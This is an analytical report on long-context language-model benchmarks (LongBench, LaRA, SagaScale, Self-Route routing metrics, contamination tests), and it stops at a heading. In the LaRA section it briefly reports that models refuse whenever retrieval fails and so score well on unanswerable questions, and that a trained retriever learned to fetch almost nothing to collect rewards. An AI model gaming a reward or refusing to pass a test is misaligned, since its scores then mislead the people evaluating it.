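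Five leading models (Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5, Claude-4-Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507) drafted questions about each document, with reference answers, worked solutions and the reasons for each question's design. An annotator checked the drafts, chose the best and corrected it if necessary, and a specialist reviewed the result. Later, two annotators independently checked each part of the reference answer, then looked through the five models' answers for anything the reference answer had missed.

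Chen and colleagues tested this procedure by having people alone, models alone and the two together write samples for the same 50 documents. Three experts graded the samples from 0 to 1. The average was 0.96 for the joint method, 0.95 for people alone and 0.90 for models alone. Since the joint method scored only slightly higher than people alone, its main benefit was speed. The time people needed on their own rose steeply with document length.

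This procedure could also favour the models that wrote the drafts. All five were among the top six of the 46 models tested. That may be because they were the strongest available, but some of the questions and answers may also suit the way they tend to respond.

### The three findings from 46 models

Chen and colleagues first conclude that training for long contexts helps far more than making a model larger, but one of their examples supports a weaker claim. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, scored 31.3. An updated version, with a 256,000-token window instead of 128,000, scored 36.8. This beat the older 8-billion-parameter model (33.4) but not the 14-billion one (37.1) or the 32-billion one (40.3), so the update helped about as much as tripling the model's size. Some of the gain may also have come from other changes in training. Comparisons with reasoning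 switched on are less controlled, because models with 256,000-token windows could write up to 32,000 tokens and the others only 8,000.

They also found that models often can't make good use of the full window their developers advertise. Most models' scores fell as the documents grew, though Gemini-2.5-Pro's fell only slightly, from 74.5 at 8,000 tokens to 71.8 at 256,000. MiniMax-Text-01 accepts 4 million tokens but scored 45.0 overall with a reasoning prompt, below many models with 128,000-token windows. This is weaker evidence, since a model with a low overall score may be weak at every length. GPT and Claude models tended to do better in English, and GLM and Kimi models in Chinese.

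Reasoning before answering mainly helps models trained to do it. It raised Claude-4-Sonnet's score from 56.1 to 69.9 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 51.7 to 67.8. A prompt to reason step by step raised the score of Llama-3.1-405B, an ordinary chat model, only from 40.1 to 40.7. But the same kind of prompt raised the score of Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, nominally a non-reasoning model, from 52.5 to 63.8, so the distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't sharp.

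### Published scores of recent models

LongBench Pro's results date from January 2026 and include no model released that year. Gemini-2.5-Pro led with 73.4, followed by GPT-5 with 72.6 and Claude-4-Sonnet with 69.9. All three used reasoning, and each score is the average of three runs. The testers cut the middle out of any document that didn't fit in a model's context window.

The LongBench v2 leaderboard has nothing later than July 2025, so newer scores come mostly from model developers. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares Moonshot's model with four rivals that the company tested itself. The model card on Hugging Face, also titled *Kimi K2.5*, specifies identical prompts and inputs of about 128,000 tokens. Alibaba's Qwen team published a score for its Qwen3.5-397B-A17B model in 2026 and also lists scores for smaller versions.

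| Model | LongBench v2 score | Reasoning | Input limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.2 | High | About 128,000 tokens | *Kimi K2.5*, February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.4 | Extended | About 128,000 tokens | *Kimi K2.5*, February 2026 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 63.3 | On | Not stated | *LongBench v2* leaderboard, 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 63.2 | On by default | Not stated | Qwen, 2026 |
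| Kimi K2.5 | 61.0 | On | About 128,000 tokens | *Kimi K2.5*, February 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.6 | On by default | Not stated | Qwen, 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 59.8 | On | About 128,000 tokens | *Kimi K2.5*, February 2026 |
| o1-preview | 57.7 | Built in | 128,000 tokens, middle cut | Bai and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.5 | Extra high | About 128,000 tokens | *Kimi K2.5*, February 2026 |

Given the margin of error, the models between 60 and 65 are too close to rank. GPT-5.2's score is surprisingly low, below that of o1-preview from 2024. Moonshot found the GPT-5.2 service unstable, and in its vision tests it counted the roughly 10 per cent of requests that returned nothing as wrong answers. Similar failures on LongBench v2 would explain part of the result, but Moonshot gives no failure rate for that test. Qwen's comparison has exactly the same figures for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and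 Gemini 3 Pro, so Qwen probably copied them rather than measuring them independently.

Both developers also report scores on AA-LCR, which the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis built to test reasoning over long documents. The models rank quite differently on it than on LongBench v2. In Moonshot's runs, GPT-5.2 came first of the five models with 72.3, and Gemini 3 Pro came fourth with 65.3. These scores are averages over three runs, with the same reasoning settings as for LongBench v2. A lead on one long-context benchmark therefore may not carry over to another, even when both use demanding questions about long texts.

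OpenAI and Anthropic have instead publicised results on multi-needle tests such as MRCR. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one. According to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 per cent on the eight-needle version at 1 million tokens, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below 40 per cent. The software developer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 per cent on OpenAI's eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent at 512,000 to 1 million.

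These tests cover texts longer than Moonshot's 128,000-token limit, and a program can generate as many new items as needed. GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence that it can find and tell apart passages in a very long text. Because the tests are synthetic, the result is weaker evidence that it could identify the murderer in a novel.

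## What does LaRA measure, and how is a router between retrieval and full reading scored?

Li and colleagues built LaRA to compare retrieval (RAG) with full reading (LC), after earlier studies had disagreed about which gives better answers. Some of its questions favour retrieval and others favour full reading, so it is also useful for developing routers that choose between the two. Chen and colleagues developed a router on LaRA and defined the measures used to score it. One of these measures, route accuracy, can be high even for a router that never chooses full reading.

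### Why earlier studies disagreed

In 2023 Xu and colleagues reported that retrieval improved large models at every context length they tried. A year later, *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* reached the opposite conclusion. On seven LongBench datasets, reading the full text (LC) beat retrieval (RAG) by 3.6 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 7.6 with Gemini-1.5-Pro and 13.1 with GPT-4o. RAG won with GPT-3.5-Turbo on two much longer datasets from ∞Bench, whose texts far exceeded that model's 16,000-token window. Yu, Xu and Akkiraju replied with *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024), which found that RAG could beat LC on ∞Bench if the retrieved passages stayed in their original order and weren't too numerous. The first LongBench supported neither side, since retrieval helped a model with a small window but not one with a larger one.

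Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs*, reviewed nine studies that compare or combine the two methods and found several reasons why their results conflict. The studies used models of different sizes and different ways of searching. Their overall scores averaged different mixtures of datasets, so a dataset that suits one method could decide the result. Most used only a few datasets with about 200 questions each. A score near 50 per cent on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 7 points, as large as many of the disputed differences.

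LaRA adds that many texts in older benchmarks were too short for a meaningful comparison. The research papers in Qasper, for example, average 4,912 tokens. RAG systems typically pass the model 5 to 20 chunks of 300 to 600 tokens each, or 1,500 to 12,000 tokens in total, so retrieval could return an entire paper. LaRA also criticises these benchmarks for cutting out the middle of long documents and for using texts that models had probably seen in training.

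### LaRA's documents and questions

LaRA has 2,326 questions about three types of document, in two length groups called 32k and 128k. Documents mostly have 20,000 to 30,000 tokens in the 32k group and 80,000 to 120,000 in the 128k group, so they fit in the context windows of the models tested without being cut.

The novels are classics from Project Gutenberg, with shorter works in the 32k group. The financial statements are 2024 quarterly and annual reports from companies listed in the United States. Single research papers would be too short, so Li and colleagues joined several 2024 papers linked by citations.

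| Task | Example, shortened | Questions at 32k | Questions at 128k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | How much cash did financing provide last quarter? | 276 | 489 |
| Reasoning | What share of the liabilities taken on in a merger were warrants? | 230 | 374 |
| Comparison | How did current assets and current liabilities each change over the quarter? | 151 | 198 |
| Hallucination detection | What flower did Alexander put on Violet's grave? (The novel doesn't mention one.) | 230 | 378 |

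The answer to a location question is in one sentence or paragraph, possibly in different words. A reasoning question needs a calculation or an inference, and a comparison question needs information from two parts of the document. A hallucination question sounds answerable but isn't, and the right response is that the text doesn't contain the information.

GPT-4o wrote most of the questions. For each task and document type, Li and colleagues wrote a few seed questions with answers. They gave GPT-4o these seeds, a list of rules and some text, and asked for similar questions. People then checked a sample. If too few questions passed, the team revised the seeds and the prompt and generated a new batch. The choice of seeds affected the quality of the questions more than anything else.

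When GPT-4o was given a whole document, it tended to take answers from the beginning and the end. For location and reasoning questions, the team therefore split the novels and financial statements into segments of about 10,000 tokens and had it write questions on one segment at a time, which spread the answers evenly through the text. For comparison questions, GPT-4o received two segments from the same document. The even spread also let the team test whether an answer's position matters. LC was less accurate when the answer was near the middle, especially with weaker models, while RAG showed no clear pattern.

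Models have almost certainly seen the novels in training, so Li and colleagues changed the characters' names. GPT-4o listed the people in each passage of about 500 tokens, and the team merged the lists. Given the merged list and the novel's title, GPT-4o then worked out which names referred to the same character and gave each character one new name. This step relies on GPT-4o already knowing the novel, and a model that knows the plot that well might recognise it under the new names.

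### The GPT-4o judge

GPT-4o also marks each answer, as either "True" or "False". To check it, Li and colleagues had people mark 800 answers, 100 per task from each of two models. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *Pₒ* is the share of answers on which the judge and the person agree, and *Pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. The lowest kappa was 0.90, for Qwen-2.5-7B on comparison questions. That model got about 40 per cent of them right, so chance agreement was about 0.52. A kappa of 0.90 therefore means the judge and the person disagreed on about 5 answers in 100. The same calculation gives one to four disagreements in each of the other seven samples.

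This is good agreement, though the sample included only LC answers. GPT-4o also generated LaRA's questions, judged the answers and was one of the models tested. The reference answers limit how far it can favour itself when judging, but its questions may still suit the way it processes text.

### The results in 2025

Li and colleagues tested seven open models and four commercial ones, all released in 2024. The table gives the average accuracy of LC minus that of RAG, so a positive number means LC did better.

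| Task | LC minus RAG at 32k | LC minus RAG at 128k |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +0.08 | −5.25 |
| Reasoning | +4.66 | −1.39 |
| Comparison | +15.22 | +14.30 |
| Hallucination detection | −10.38 | −22.36 |
| Overall | +2.40 | −3.68 |

In the overall figures, RAG overtakes LC as documents get longer, but Mistral-Nemo-12B accounts for most of RAG's lead at 128k. It scored 15.2 with LC and 53.3 with RAG, so it could hardly use a text of that length. Without that model, RAG's lead falls from 3.68 points to 0.23.

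RAG's lead also depends on the unanswerable questions. The overall score is an unweighted average of the four tasks, and on the other three LC was ahead by about 2.6 points even at 128k. Weighting the tasks by their number of questions would widen RAG's lead to about 6 points. LaRA's main result therefore depends on how the scores are averaged, a problem that also made the earlier studies hard to compare.

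The differences between models are clearer. At 128k, LC beat RAG by 6.9 points with GPT-4o, 7.9 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.7 with Gemini 1.5 Pro. RAG won by 6.7 points with Llama-3.3-70B and 7.4 with Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well with either method. Models that handle long texts well generally did better with the whole document, while most of the others did better when retrieval shortened it.

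RAG did badly on comparison questions for two main reasons. Some questions describe one side of the comparison in detail and barely mention the other, so the search finds passages about only the first. Others use abstract terms that don't resemble the wording of the relevant passages.

### What happens as a model receives more passages

LaRA's RAG system passes only five chunks to the model. In *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025) varied that number on a test set from LaRA. The table shows average scores at 128k for four commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

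| Text given to the model | Location | Reasoning | Comparison | Hallucination detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 passage | 31.5 | 33.7 | 12.1 | 83.7 |
| 5 passages | 61.7 | 62.6 | 34.1 | 71.6 |
| 50 passages | 80.3 | 74.3 | 52.4 | 52.7 |
| Whole document | 88.0 | 76.9 | 56.6 | 58.4 |

Most of RAG's deficit on comparison questions disappeared when it retrieved 50 passages, about a quarter of the document. Part of the gap in LaRA therefore comes from the five-chunk limit, not from retrieval itself.

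The last column shows a weakness in the hallucination task. A model given a single passage usually can't answer anything, so it refuses, and refusing is always correct on this task. The same models answered only 31.5 per cent of the location questions correctly. RAG's advantage on unanswerable questions may therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse whenever the search fails.

Shim and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a small network to decide which passages to retrieve. The network quickly learned to retrieve almost nothing when it was rewarded for correct answers on the hallucination task, so from then on they used that task only for testing.

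### The objection to LaRA's question style

In *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that LaRA's method of writing questions makes them too uniform. More than 75 per cent of the reasoning questions on 128k novels begin with "why". The seed questions are a likely cause, since GPT-4o wrote the rest to resemble them. A prompt or router developed on LaRA could end up relying on "why" as a cue, which might mean something else in another dataset.

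Many "why" questions also lack the single definite answer that makes LaRA easy to judge. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the question is why Stella repeatedly thinks her father will "kill" Miles. RAG answered that Miles had been expelled from school and their father would be angry. LC added that this had happened before and that the family had high expectations. A true-or-false judge would probably accept both answers, so Chen and colleagues replaced LaRA's marking with a scale from 1 to 4, on which RAG scored 3 and LC scored 4.

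Du and colleagues also argue that writing questions from isolated segments produces simple, local questions and sometimes factual errors. GPT-4o can't take into account passages elsewhere in the novel that might change the answer. The local questions seem to me the more serious problem for comparing methods, because retrieval is better suited to a question whose evidence lies within 10,000 tokens than to one about the whole plot.

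### Comparisons with newer models

Du and colleagues built SagaScale to ask broader questions about novels. Its 1,124 questions cover 103 books, and the English books average more than 250,000 tokens. A language model wrote the questions using encyclopedia summaries of each plot, which the models under test don't receive. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three models that accept a million tokens. In agentic RAG, the model can run up to eight searches of its own before it answers.

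| Model | RAG | Agentic RAG | LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

On SagaScale, LC easily beat RAG with the two stronger models but made little difference with the weakest, much as in LaRA. Across all the models tested, on books that fit in their windows, LC beat ordinary RAG by 10.9 points on average and agentic RAG by 4.4. However, ordinary RAG was a weak baseline because it retrieved only three 512-token passages from each book. SagaScale also has no deliberately unanswerable questions, the type on which RAG does best.

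Shim and colleagues' results on LaRA fit the same pattern. At 128k, their four commercial models averaged 70.0 with LC and 64.4 with RAG plus a reranker, while five small open models averaged 43.7 with LC and 54.7 with RAG plus a reranker. Their trained retriever uses only the similarity scores between the question and the passages to select a range of passages by rank. It did better than either method, with the commercial models scoring 76.2 on about half of the document's tokens and the open models scoring 61.6 on a quarter. Choosing only between five passages and the whole document therefore excludes some of the best options.

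All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The results support LC for strong models on answerable questions, but RAG remains much cheaper, which is the main reason to build a router.

### How Self-Route works

Self-Route is a simple router from *Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?*, and later studies often use it as a baseline. It has two steps:

1. The answer model receives the question and the retrieved passages, by default five chunks of 300 words. The prompt tells it to answer, or to write "unanswerable" if the passages don't contain the answer.
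2. If the model gives an answer, Self-Route accepts it. If the model writes "unanswerable", it receives the whole document and tries again.

The router needs no training, and most questions don't go on to full reading. On the seven LongBench datasets, Gemini-1.5-Pro answered 82 per cent of the questions from the retrieved passages. It used 39 per cent as many tokens as full reading and scored 2.2 points lower. GPT-4o used 61 per cent as many tokens and scored 46.8, compared with 47.0 for full reading.

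Retrieving fewer passages doesn't always save money, because with very few, the model more often writes "unanswerable" and then has to read the whole document. Average cost was lowest at five passages.

Self-Route depends on the model correctly identifying whether its passages are sufficient, and Chen and colleagues describe errors in both directions. In the question about Stella, the passages gave a plausible partial answer, so the model was not given the rest of the story. In another case, the passages included the time darkness fell, "five minutes before seven", but the model still output "unanswerable".

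LaRA's hallucination questions cause a more systematic problem for Self-Route. When a document doesn't contain the answer, a model given a few retrieved passages should decline to answer. Self-Route can't distinguish that correct refusal from a failed search, so it sends the question to full reading, which wastes money and gives the model another chance to hallucinate. In Shim and colleagues' test at 128k, the commercial models scored 74.1 on these questions with RAG but 57.5 with Self-Route, about the same as with LC.

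### Ideal label, route accuracy and LC rate

To score a router, Chen and colleagues run both methods on every question and mark both answers. The ideal label is the choice the router should have made:

$$\text{ideal label} = \begin{cases} \text{LC} & \text{if LC scores strictly higher than RAG} \\ \text{RAG} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When RAG and full reading tie, the ideal label is RAG because it is cheaper, even if both answers are wrong. Route accuracy is the share of questions on which the router's choice matches the ideal label. The LC rate is the share of questions the router sends to full reading, a rough measure of cost.

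Ten invented questions about a company's annual report show how these measures work. The scores run from 1 to 4. The last column gives the choices of a cautious router that often picks LC.

| Question | RAG score | LC score | Ideal label | Cautious router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Date of the annual meeting | 4 | 4 | RAG | RAG |
| 2. Number of employees | 4 | 4 | RAG | RAG |
| 3. Name of the auditor | 4 | 4 | RAG | LC |
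| 4. Chief executive's salary | 4 | 4 | RAG | LC |
| 5. Reason for the fall in profit | 3 | 3 | RAG | LC |
| 6. A difficult tax calculation | 1 | 1 | RAG | LC |
| 7. A planned merger the report never mentions | 4 | 1 | RAG | RAG |
| 8. Growth of two divisions compared | 1 | 4 | LC | LC |
| 9. Changes in the main risks since last year | 2 | 4 | LC | LC |
| 10. Total cost of all acquisitions | 3 | 4 | LC | LC |

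Only three questions need LC. A router that always picks RAG is therefore right on the other seven without looking at any of them.

| Router | Route accuracy | LC rate | Average answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always RAG | 70% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Always LC | 30% | 100% | 3.3 |
| Cautious router | 60% | 70% | 3.6 |
| Ideal choices | 100% | 30% | 3.6 |

The cautious router gets the best possible answers but has lower route accuracy than always picking RAG, because route accuracy counts every error equally, whether it wastes a few cents or turns a right answer into a wrong one. The router's four errors only waste money, whereas always picking RAG loses six points on questions 8 to 10.

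If LC is strictly better on a share *p* of the questions, a router that always picks RAG has a route accuracy of 1 − *p*. For example, if LC is strictly better on one question in ten, the router's route accuracy is 90 per cent.

The same thing happens on LaRA. Chen and colleagues tested 12 answer-model settings, and always picking RAG had a route accuracy between 0.60 and 0.82, higher than Self-Route's in every setting. With Qwen3-235B in its non-reasoning mode, for example, always picking RAG scored 0.66 and Self-Route 0.56. But Self-Route's answers were better, averaging 3.39 out of 4 against 3.32, because it sent 41 per cent of the questions to full reading.

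The unanswerable questions account for much of Self-Route's low route accuracy. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown by task for Qwen3-235B, route accuracy was 0.22 on those questions and between 0.53 and 0.69 on the others. Weighted by the number of test questions, the average is about 0.52 overall and 0.62 without the unanswerable ones.

A fair report of a router therefore needs its answer score, LC rate and route accuracy, along with the results of always picking RAG. Giving route accuracy separately for the two ideal labels, RAG and LC, also helps. In the invented example, always picking RAG is right on all seven RAG questions and none of the three LC questions, while the cautious router is right on three of the RAG questions and all three LC questions.

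A question's ideal label can change with the answer model, the search system and the marking scale. The question about Stella gets the label LC on the four-point scale, but under true-or-false marking it would probably be a tie and get the label RAG. Chen and colleagues' judge also marks both answers in a single prompt, so position bias could decide close cases.

The LC rate is only a rough guide to cost because it counts a 25,000-token document the same as a 100,000-token one. Chen and colleagues estimate that full reading of 100,000 tokens with Qwen3-235B costs about $0.028, and that Self-Route's first step costs about $0.00076. Full reading is about 37 times as expensive, so the first step adds little to the total cost even when Self-Route discards its result.

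## Does a high score show that a model can use a long context?

A high score on a long-context benchmark suggests that the model read and used the document, but there are other possible explanations. The model may have already known or guessed the answers, or it may be good at such questions at any length. The score may also be due to how the tester fitted the text into the window, the scoring rule, or the choice of tasks. Researchers have examined each of these explanations, usually by changing one part of the test and measuring how much the score changes.

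### Scores without the document

The simplest check is to ask the questions and leave out the document. Bai and colleagues did this with five models on LongBench v2, where chance is 25 per cent. The models scored between 25.8 and 33.1. Three of them were within 3 points of chance, which is inside the margin of error. Qwen2.5-72B scored 30.0, no better than always choosing C. Only GPT-4o, with 33.1, was clearly higher. Its results by category vary a good deal:

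| Category | GPT-4o with the document | GPT-4o without it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 48.6 | 40.0 |
| Questions on several documents | 44.0 | 25.6 |
| Learning from a long text | 58.0 | 32.1 |
| Long dialogue histories | 46.2 | 38.5 |
| Code repositories | 56.0 | 34.0 |
| Tables and knowledge graphs | 51.5 | 18.2 |
| Overall | 50.1 | 33.1 |

GPT-4o answered only 15 more of the 175 single-document questions correctly when it was given the document, a gain of 8.6 points. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of the novels and code repositories in training. A model can also rule out implausible options without knowing the text. Correct answers reached in either of these ways are not evidence that the model read the document.

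A standard correction for guessing makes the comparison clearer. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected score *s* and the share *k* are related by

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

For GPT-4o, *k* is 33 per cent with the documents and 11 per cent without them. On single-document questions, it is 31 per cent with the documents and 20 per cent without them, so GPT-4o could have got nearly two thirds of that result without reading the documents. It may still have read them, because a model can know an answer and also be able to find it in the text.

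Bai and colleagues replaced the names in the knowledge graphs with anonymous labels, which helps prevent models from answering those questions from memory. Without the documents, all five models scored below chance on tables and knowledge graphs, and two of them got only 2 of the 33 questions right. The models may have declined to choose an option when there was no table to consult, which counts as a wrong answer. If so, a no-document score can understate how well a model could have done by guessing.

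### The perfect score attributed to NarrativeQA

Li and colleagues write in the LaRA paper that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 100 per cent on NarrativeQA, whose documents average 84,770 tokens, and they treat this as evidence that models have memorised older datasets. They cite *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the LOFT benchmark. But LOFT doesn't include NarrativeQA. Gemini's only perfect score on LOFT's text tasks was on Natural Questions, abbreviated as "NQ". Li and colleagues abbreviate NarrativeQA as "NQA", so they probably confused the two.

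The task with the perfect score was also different from answering questions about a novel. Gemini received a search query and 883 short passages, and had to give the number of the passage that answered the query. Gemini still scored 0.91 out of 1 when the passages contained only their titles, presumably because a title such as "WWE Raw" is enough to match a query about Monday Night Raw.

Even a genuine score of 100 per cent on NarrativeQA would be weak evidence of memorisation, since a model could also achieve it by using the document well. Telling the two apart requires a test without the document. When Lee and colleagues removed the passages in such a test, Gemini's question-answering score fell from 0.84 to 0.37 on Natural Questions, from 0.75 to 0.33 on HotpotQA and from 0.55 to 0.10 on MuSiQue. Gemini therefore relied heavily on the passages, although it could answer about a third of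 the questions in the first two datasets without them.

### Contamination in older and newer tests

*LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave nine models the questions without the passages from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, which are all part of the first LongBench. GPT-4o's answers exactly matched the reference on 41 per cent of questions in HotpotQA, 35 per cent in 2WikiMultihopQA and 27 per cent in MuSiQue. With the passages, it scored 69 per cent on HotpotQA and 72 per cent on 2WikiMultihopQA.

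These figures don't prove contamination in the strict sense, which requires the test material itself to have been in the training data. The answers are facts from Wikipedia, so a model could have learned them from many other pages. But where it learned them hardly matters for judging whether it can use a long context.

Fang and colleagues also tried two tests that keep the passages but change the question. In the first, they reworded the question without changing its meaning, expecting models that rely on memory to do worse. Qwen3-8B's score on 2WikiMultihopQA fell from 83 to 50 per cent, but GPT-4o's stayed at 72 and four of the nine models improved, so sensitivity to wording is an unreliable sign of memory. In the second, they altered the question so that the old answer should no longer be right. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40 per cent of these HotpotQA questions, compared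 with 18 per cent for GPT-4o. A model that has memorised nothing could also make this mistake by reading carelessly.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence. The study covers four base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. The researchers showed each model some test questions, let it write more, and checked whether those it wrote matched other items in the same test. They counted a match only if the question, its options or context, and the reference answer were all complete. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 per cent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base reproduced 6.7 per cent.

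These percentages are minimums, because a model can learn from a test item without being able to recite it. The study's 20 benchmarks cover subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and code, so the study shows that leakage is still a problem but not how much of LongBench has leaked. A leaked long-context item would also be harder to detect this way if the model had to reproduce the whole document.

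### Renaming, rewriting and recent documents

Changing the names in a text should make memorised answers useless. *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a benchmark that asks the same questions at five text lengths, from 16,000 to 256,000 words. Annotators replaced selected keywords and phrases throughout the text, question and answer, then checked for contradictions. On a dataset built from Wikipedia questions, the replacements reduced the score of Yi-6B-200k, a small open model, from 16.11 to 6.06 without the document. With the document, the model scored 23.55 at 16,000 words but 2.01 at 256,000, which was worse than its score without the document.

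Renaming characters can also damage a test. Li and colleagues found questions in ∞Bench about characters whose names no longer appeared in the book, because names had been replaced in the book or the question but not both. A model that reads perfectly will fail such a question. Even with consistent renaming, which is the aim in LaRA, a model may still recognise the plot.

Some models also detect the altered fact and answer with the real one. Yuan and colleagues reasonably treat this as a failure to follow instructions, since their prompt tells the model to rely only on the text. But the score then depends partly on instruction-following, and a model that answers with the real fact may still have read the altered one correctly.

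The same problem affects the more radical remedy in *LastingBench*. Fang and colleagues had a reasoning model find the passages that support an answer, then rewrote them with different facts, in one example replacing "Dubai" with "Mars". DeepSeek-V3's score on HotpotQA fell by 30 per cent. Rewriting the passages around a randomly chosen answer lowered scores less. Both kinds of rewriting make the memorised answer wrong, so the larger fall probably came partly from how strongly the new text contradicted what the models knew.

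Using recent documents avoids these complications, but only for a while. LaRA's financial reports and research papers date from 2024, and models released in 2026 may well have been trained on them. *100-LongBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead discards questions that a model can answer without the text. But if the questions are filtered separately for each model, different models are scored on different questions. If one model is used to filter the questions for all, a later model may be able to answer some of the remaining ones without the text. The most dependable remedy is to repeat the no-document test with every new model and publish the result beside its main score.

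### Separating long-context ability from general skill

A strong model may score well on long texts mainly because it scores well on everything. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each model with its own performance on short texts. They build texts of any chosen length by mixing one relevant article with unrelated ones. The baseline is the average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and their measure, LongScore, is the relative change from that baseline at a longer length *ℓ*:

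$$\text{Base} = \frac{S_{2k} + S_{4k} + S_{6k}}{3}, \qquad \text{LongScore}_\ell = \frac{S_\ell - \text{Base}}{\text{Base}}$$

They also applied the measure to published results on RULER, a synthetic benchmark that extends the needle test, using the score at 4,000 tokens as the baseline. Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.5 at that length and averaged 88.2 over the longer lengths, so its relative change is (88.2 − 96.5) / 96.5, or −8.6 per cent.

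| Model | Score at 4k | Average, 8k to 128k | Relative change | Change at 128k alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 96.5 | 88.2 | −8.6% | −30.9% |
| Yi 34B | 93.3 | 86.3 | −7.5% | −17.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 93.3 | 79.1 | −15.1% | −50.5% |
| LWM 7B | 82.3 | 70.8 | −13.9% | −21.0% |

Llama has the highest average score, but Yi's score falls less as the text grows. The averages don't show how late the decline comes. Llama lost only 1.7 per cent of its score at 32,000 tokens but nearly a third at 128,000, where Yi overtook it.

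LongScore becomes misleading when the baseline is low, because a model that can hardly do a task at any length has little room to get worse as the text gets longer. On Yang and colleagues' own benchmark, Llama-3.2-1B fell by 28.8 per cent, from a baseline of 28.7 to an average of 20.4 on longer texts. Qwen2.5-14B fell by 31.1 per cent, from 59.1 to 40.7. The smaller Llama model therefore ranks higher on LongScore, although Qwen's average score on longer texts was twice as high.

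Chance adds to the problem on a four-option test, because guessing scores about 25 per cent. If a model guesses every answer on long texts, its score drops by only 17 per cent if it scored 30 on short texts, but by 72 per cent if it scored 90.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies noise, and Yang and colleagues warn that the measure fluctuates when base ability is poor. In their results for questions about several documents, for example, Llama-3.1-8B was 30 per cent below its baseline at 8,000 tokens but 20 per cent above it at 128,000. The model is unlikely to have handled the longer texts so much better, and with 100 samples at each length, chance could account for much of the difference.

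Yang and colleagues argue that LongScore separates models better than raw scores do. They compared PI and NTK, two methods of extending a context window. NTK led by 2 points on the raw average and by 9 points on LongScore. But both baselines were about 19, so dividing by them makes every difference about five times larger, including random ones. The raw scores at each length are more informative here. PI was slightly ahead at the first four lengths, then fell to 0.44 at the longest, where NTK scored 12.88. Relative changes help show where a model starts to fail, but they should be reported with the raw scores.

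### How the text reaches the model

Li and colleagues' ∞Bench experiment, in which Qwen-2.5-7B read overlong books in parts and a vote decided the answer, shows how much the handling of length can matter. The books in the multiple-choice task average 184,400 tokens, so a window of 128,000 tokens leaves out about 30 per cent of an average book. The prompt told Qwen to decline if a part didn't contain the answer. The full results also cover open questions in two languages:

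| ∞Bench task and scoring | GPT-4o, middle deleted | Qwen-2.5-7B, middle deleted | Qwen-2.5-7B, parts and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| English multiple choice | 76.0 | 67.7 | 87.9 |
| English open questions, word matching | 31.5 | 20.3 | 31.2 |
| English open questions, LLM judge | 82.9 | 78.1 | 85.5 |
| Chinese open questions, word matching | 26.3 | 18.4 | 25.6 |
| Chinese open questions, LLM judge | 79.9 | 72.5 | 85.2 |

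Qwen's 12-point lead on multiple choice is weak evidence that it reads better than GPT-4o, which didn't get the same treatment and might have gained as much from it. The score of 87.9 also doesn't show that Qwen can use a whole book, because it was never given one all at once and could succeed only when a single part was enough to choose the right option. The result suggests that a single part is enough for most ∞Bench questions, and that many of the errors with the middle deleted came from the missing text.

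The order of the prompt also affects the score. Lee and colleagues normally put the question after the documents. Moving it to the front lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average over 11 LOFT datasets from 0.64 to 0.51.

*GSM-Infinite* (2025) compares full reading with retrieval on LOFT and shows how much the task and the set-up can affect the results. With 128,000 tokens of text, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.84 on Natural Questions by full reading and 0.86 with a single search. On ArguAna, where the model has to find counterarguments to a claim, it scored 0.06 by full reading and 0.64 with a single search. Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 0.84 on ArguAna by full reading, so the task doesn't inherently require a search. LOFT requires answers to give document numbers, which ordinary chunks don't contain, so the researchers added the number to every chunk before testing retrieval. Without that change, retrieval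 would have failed however good the search was.

### Scoring rules and distracting text

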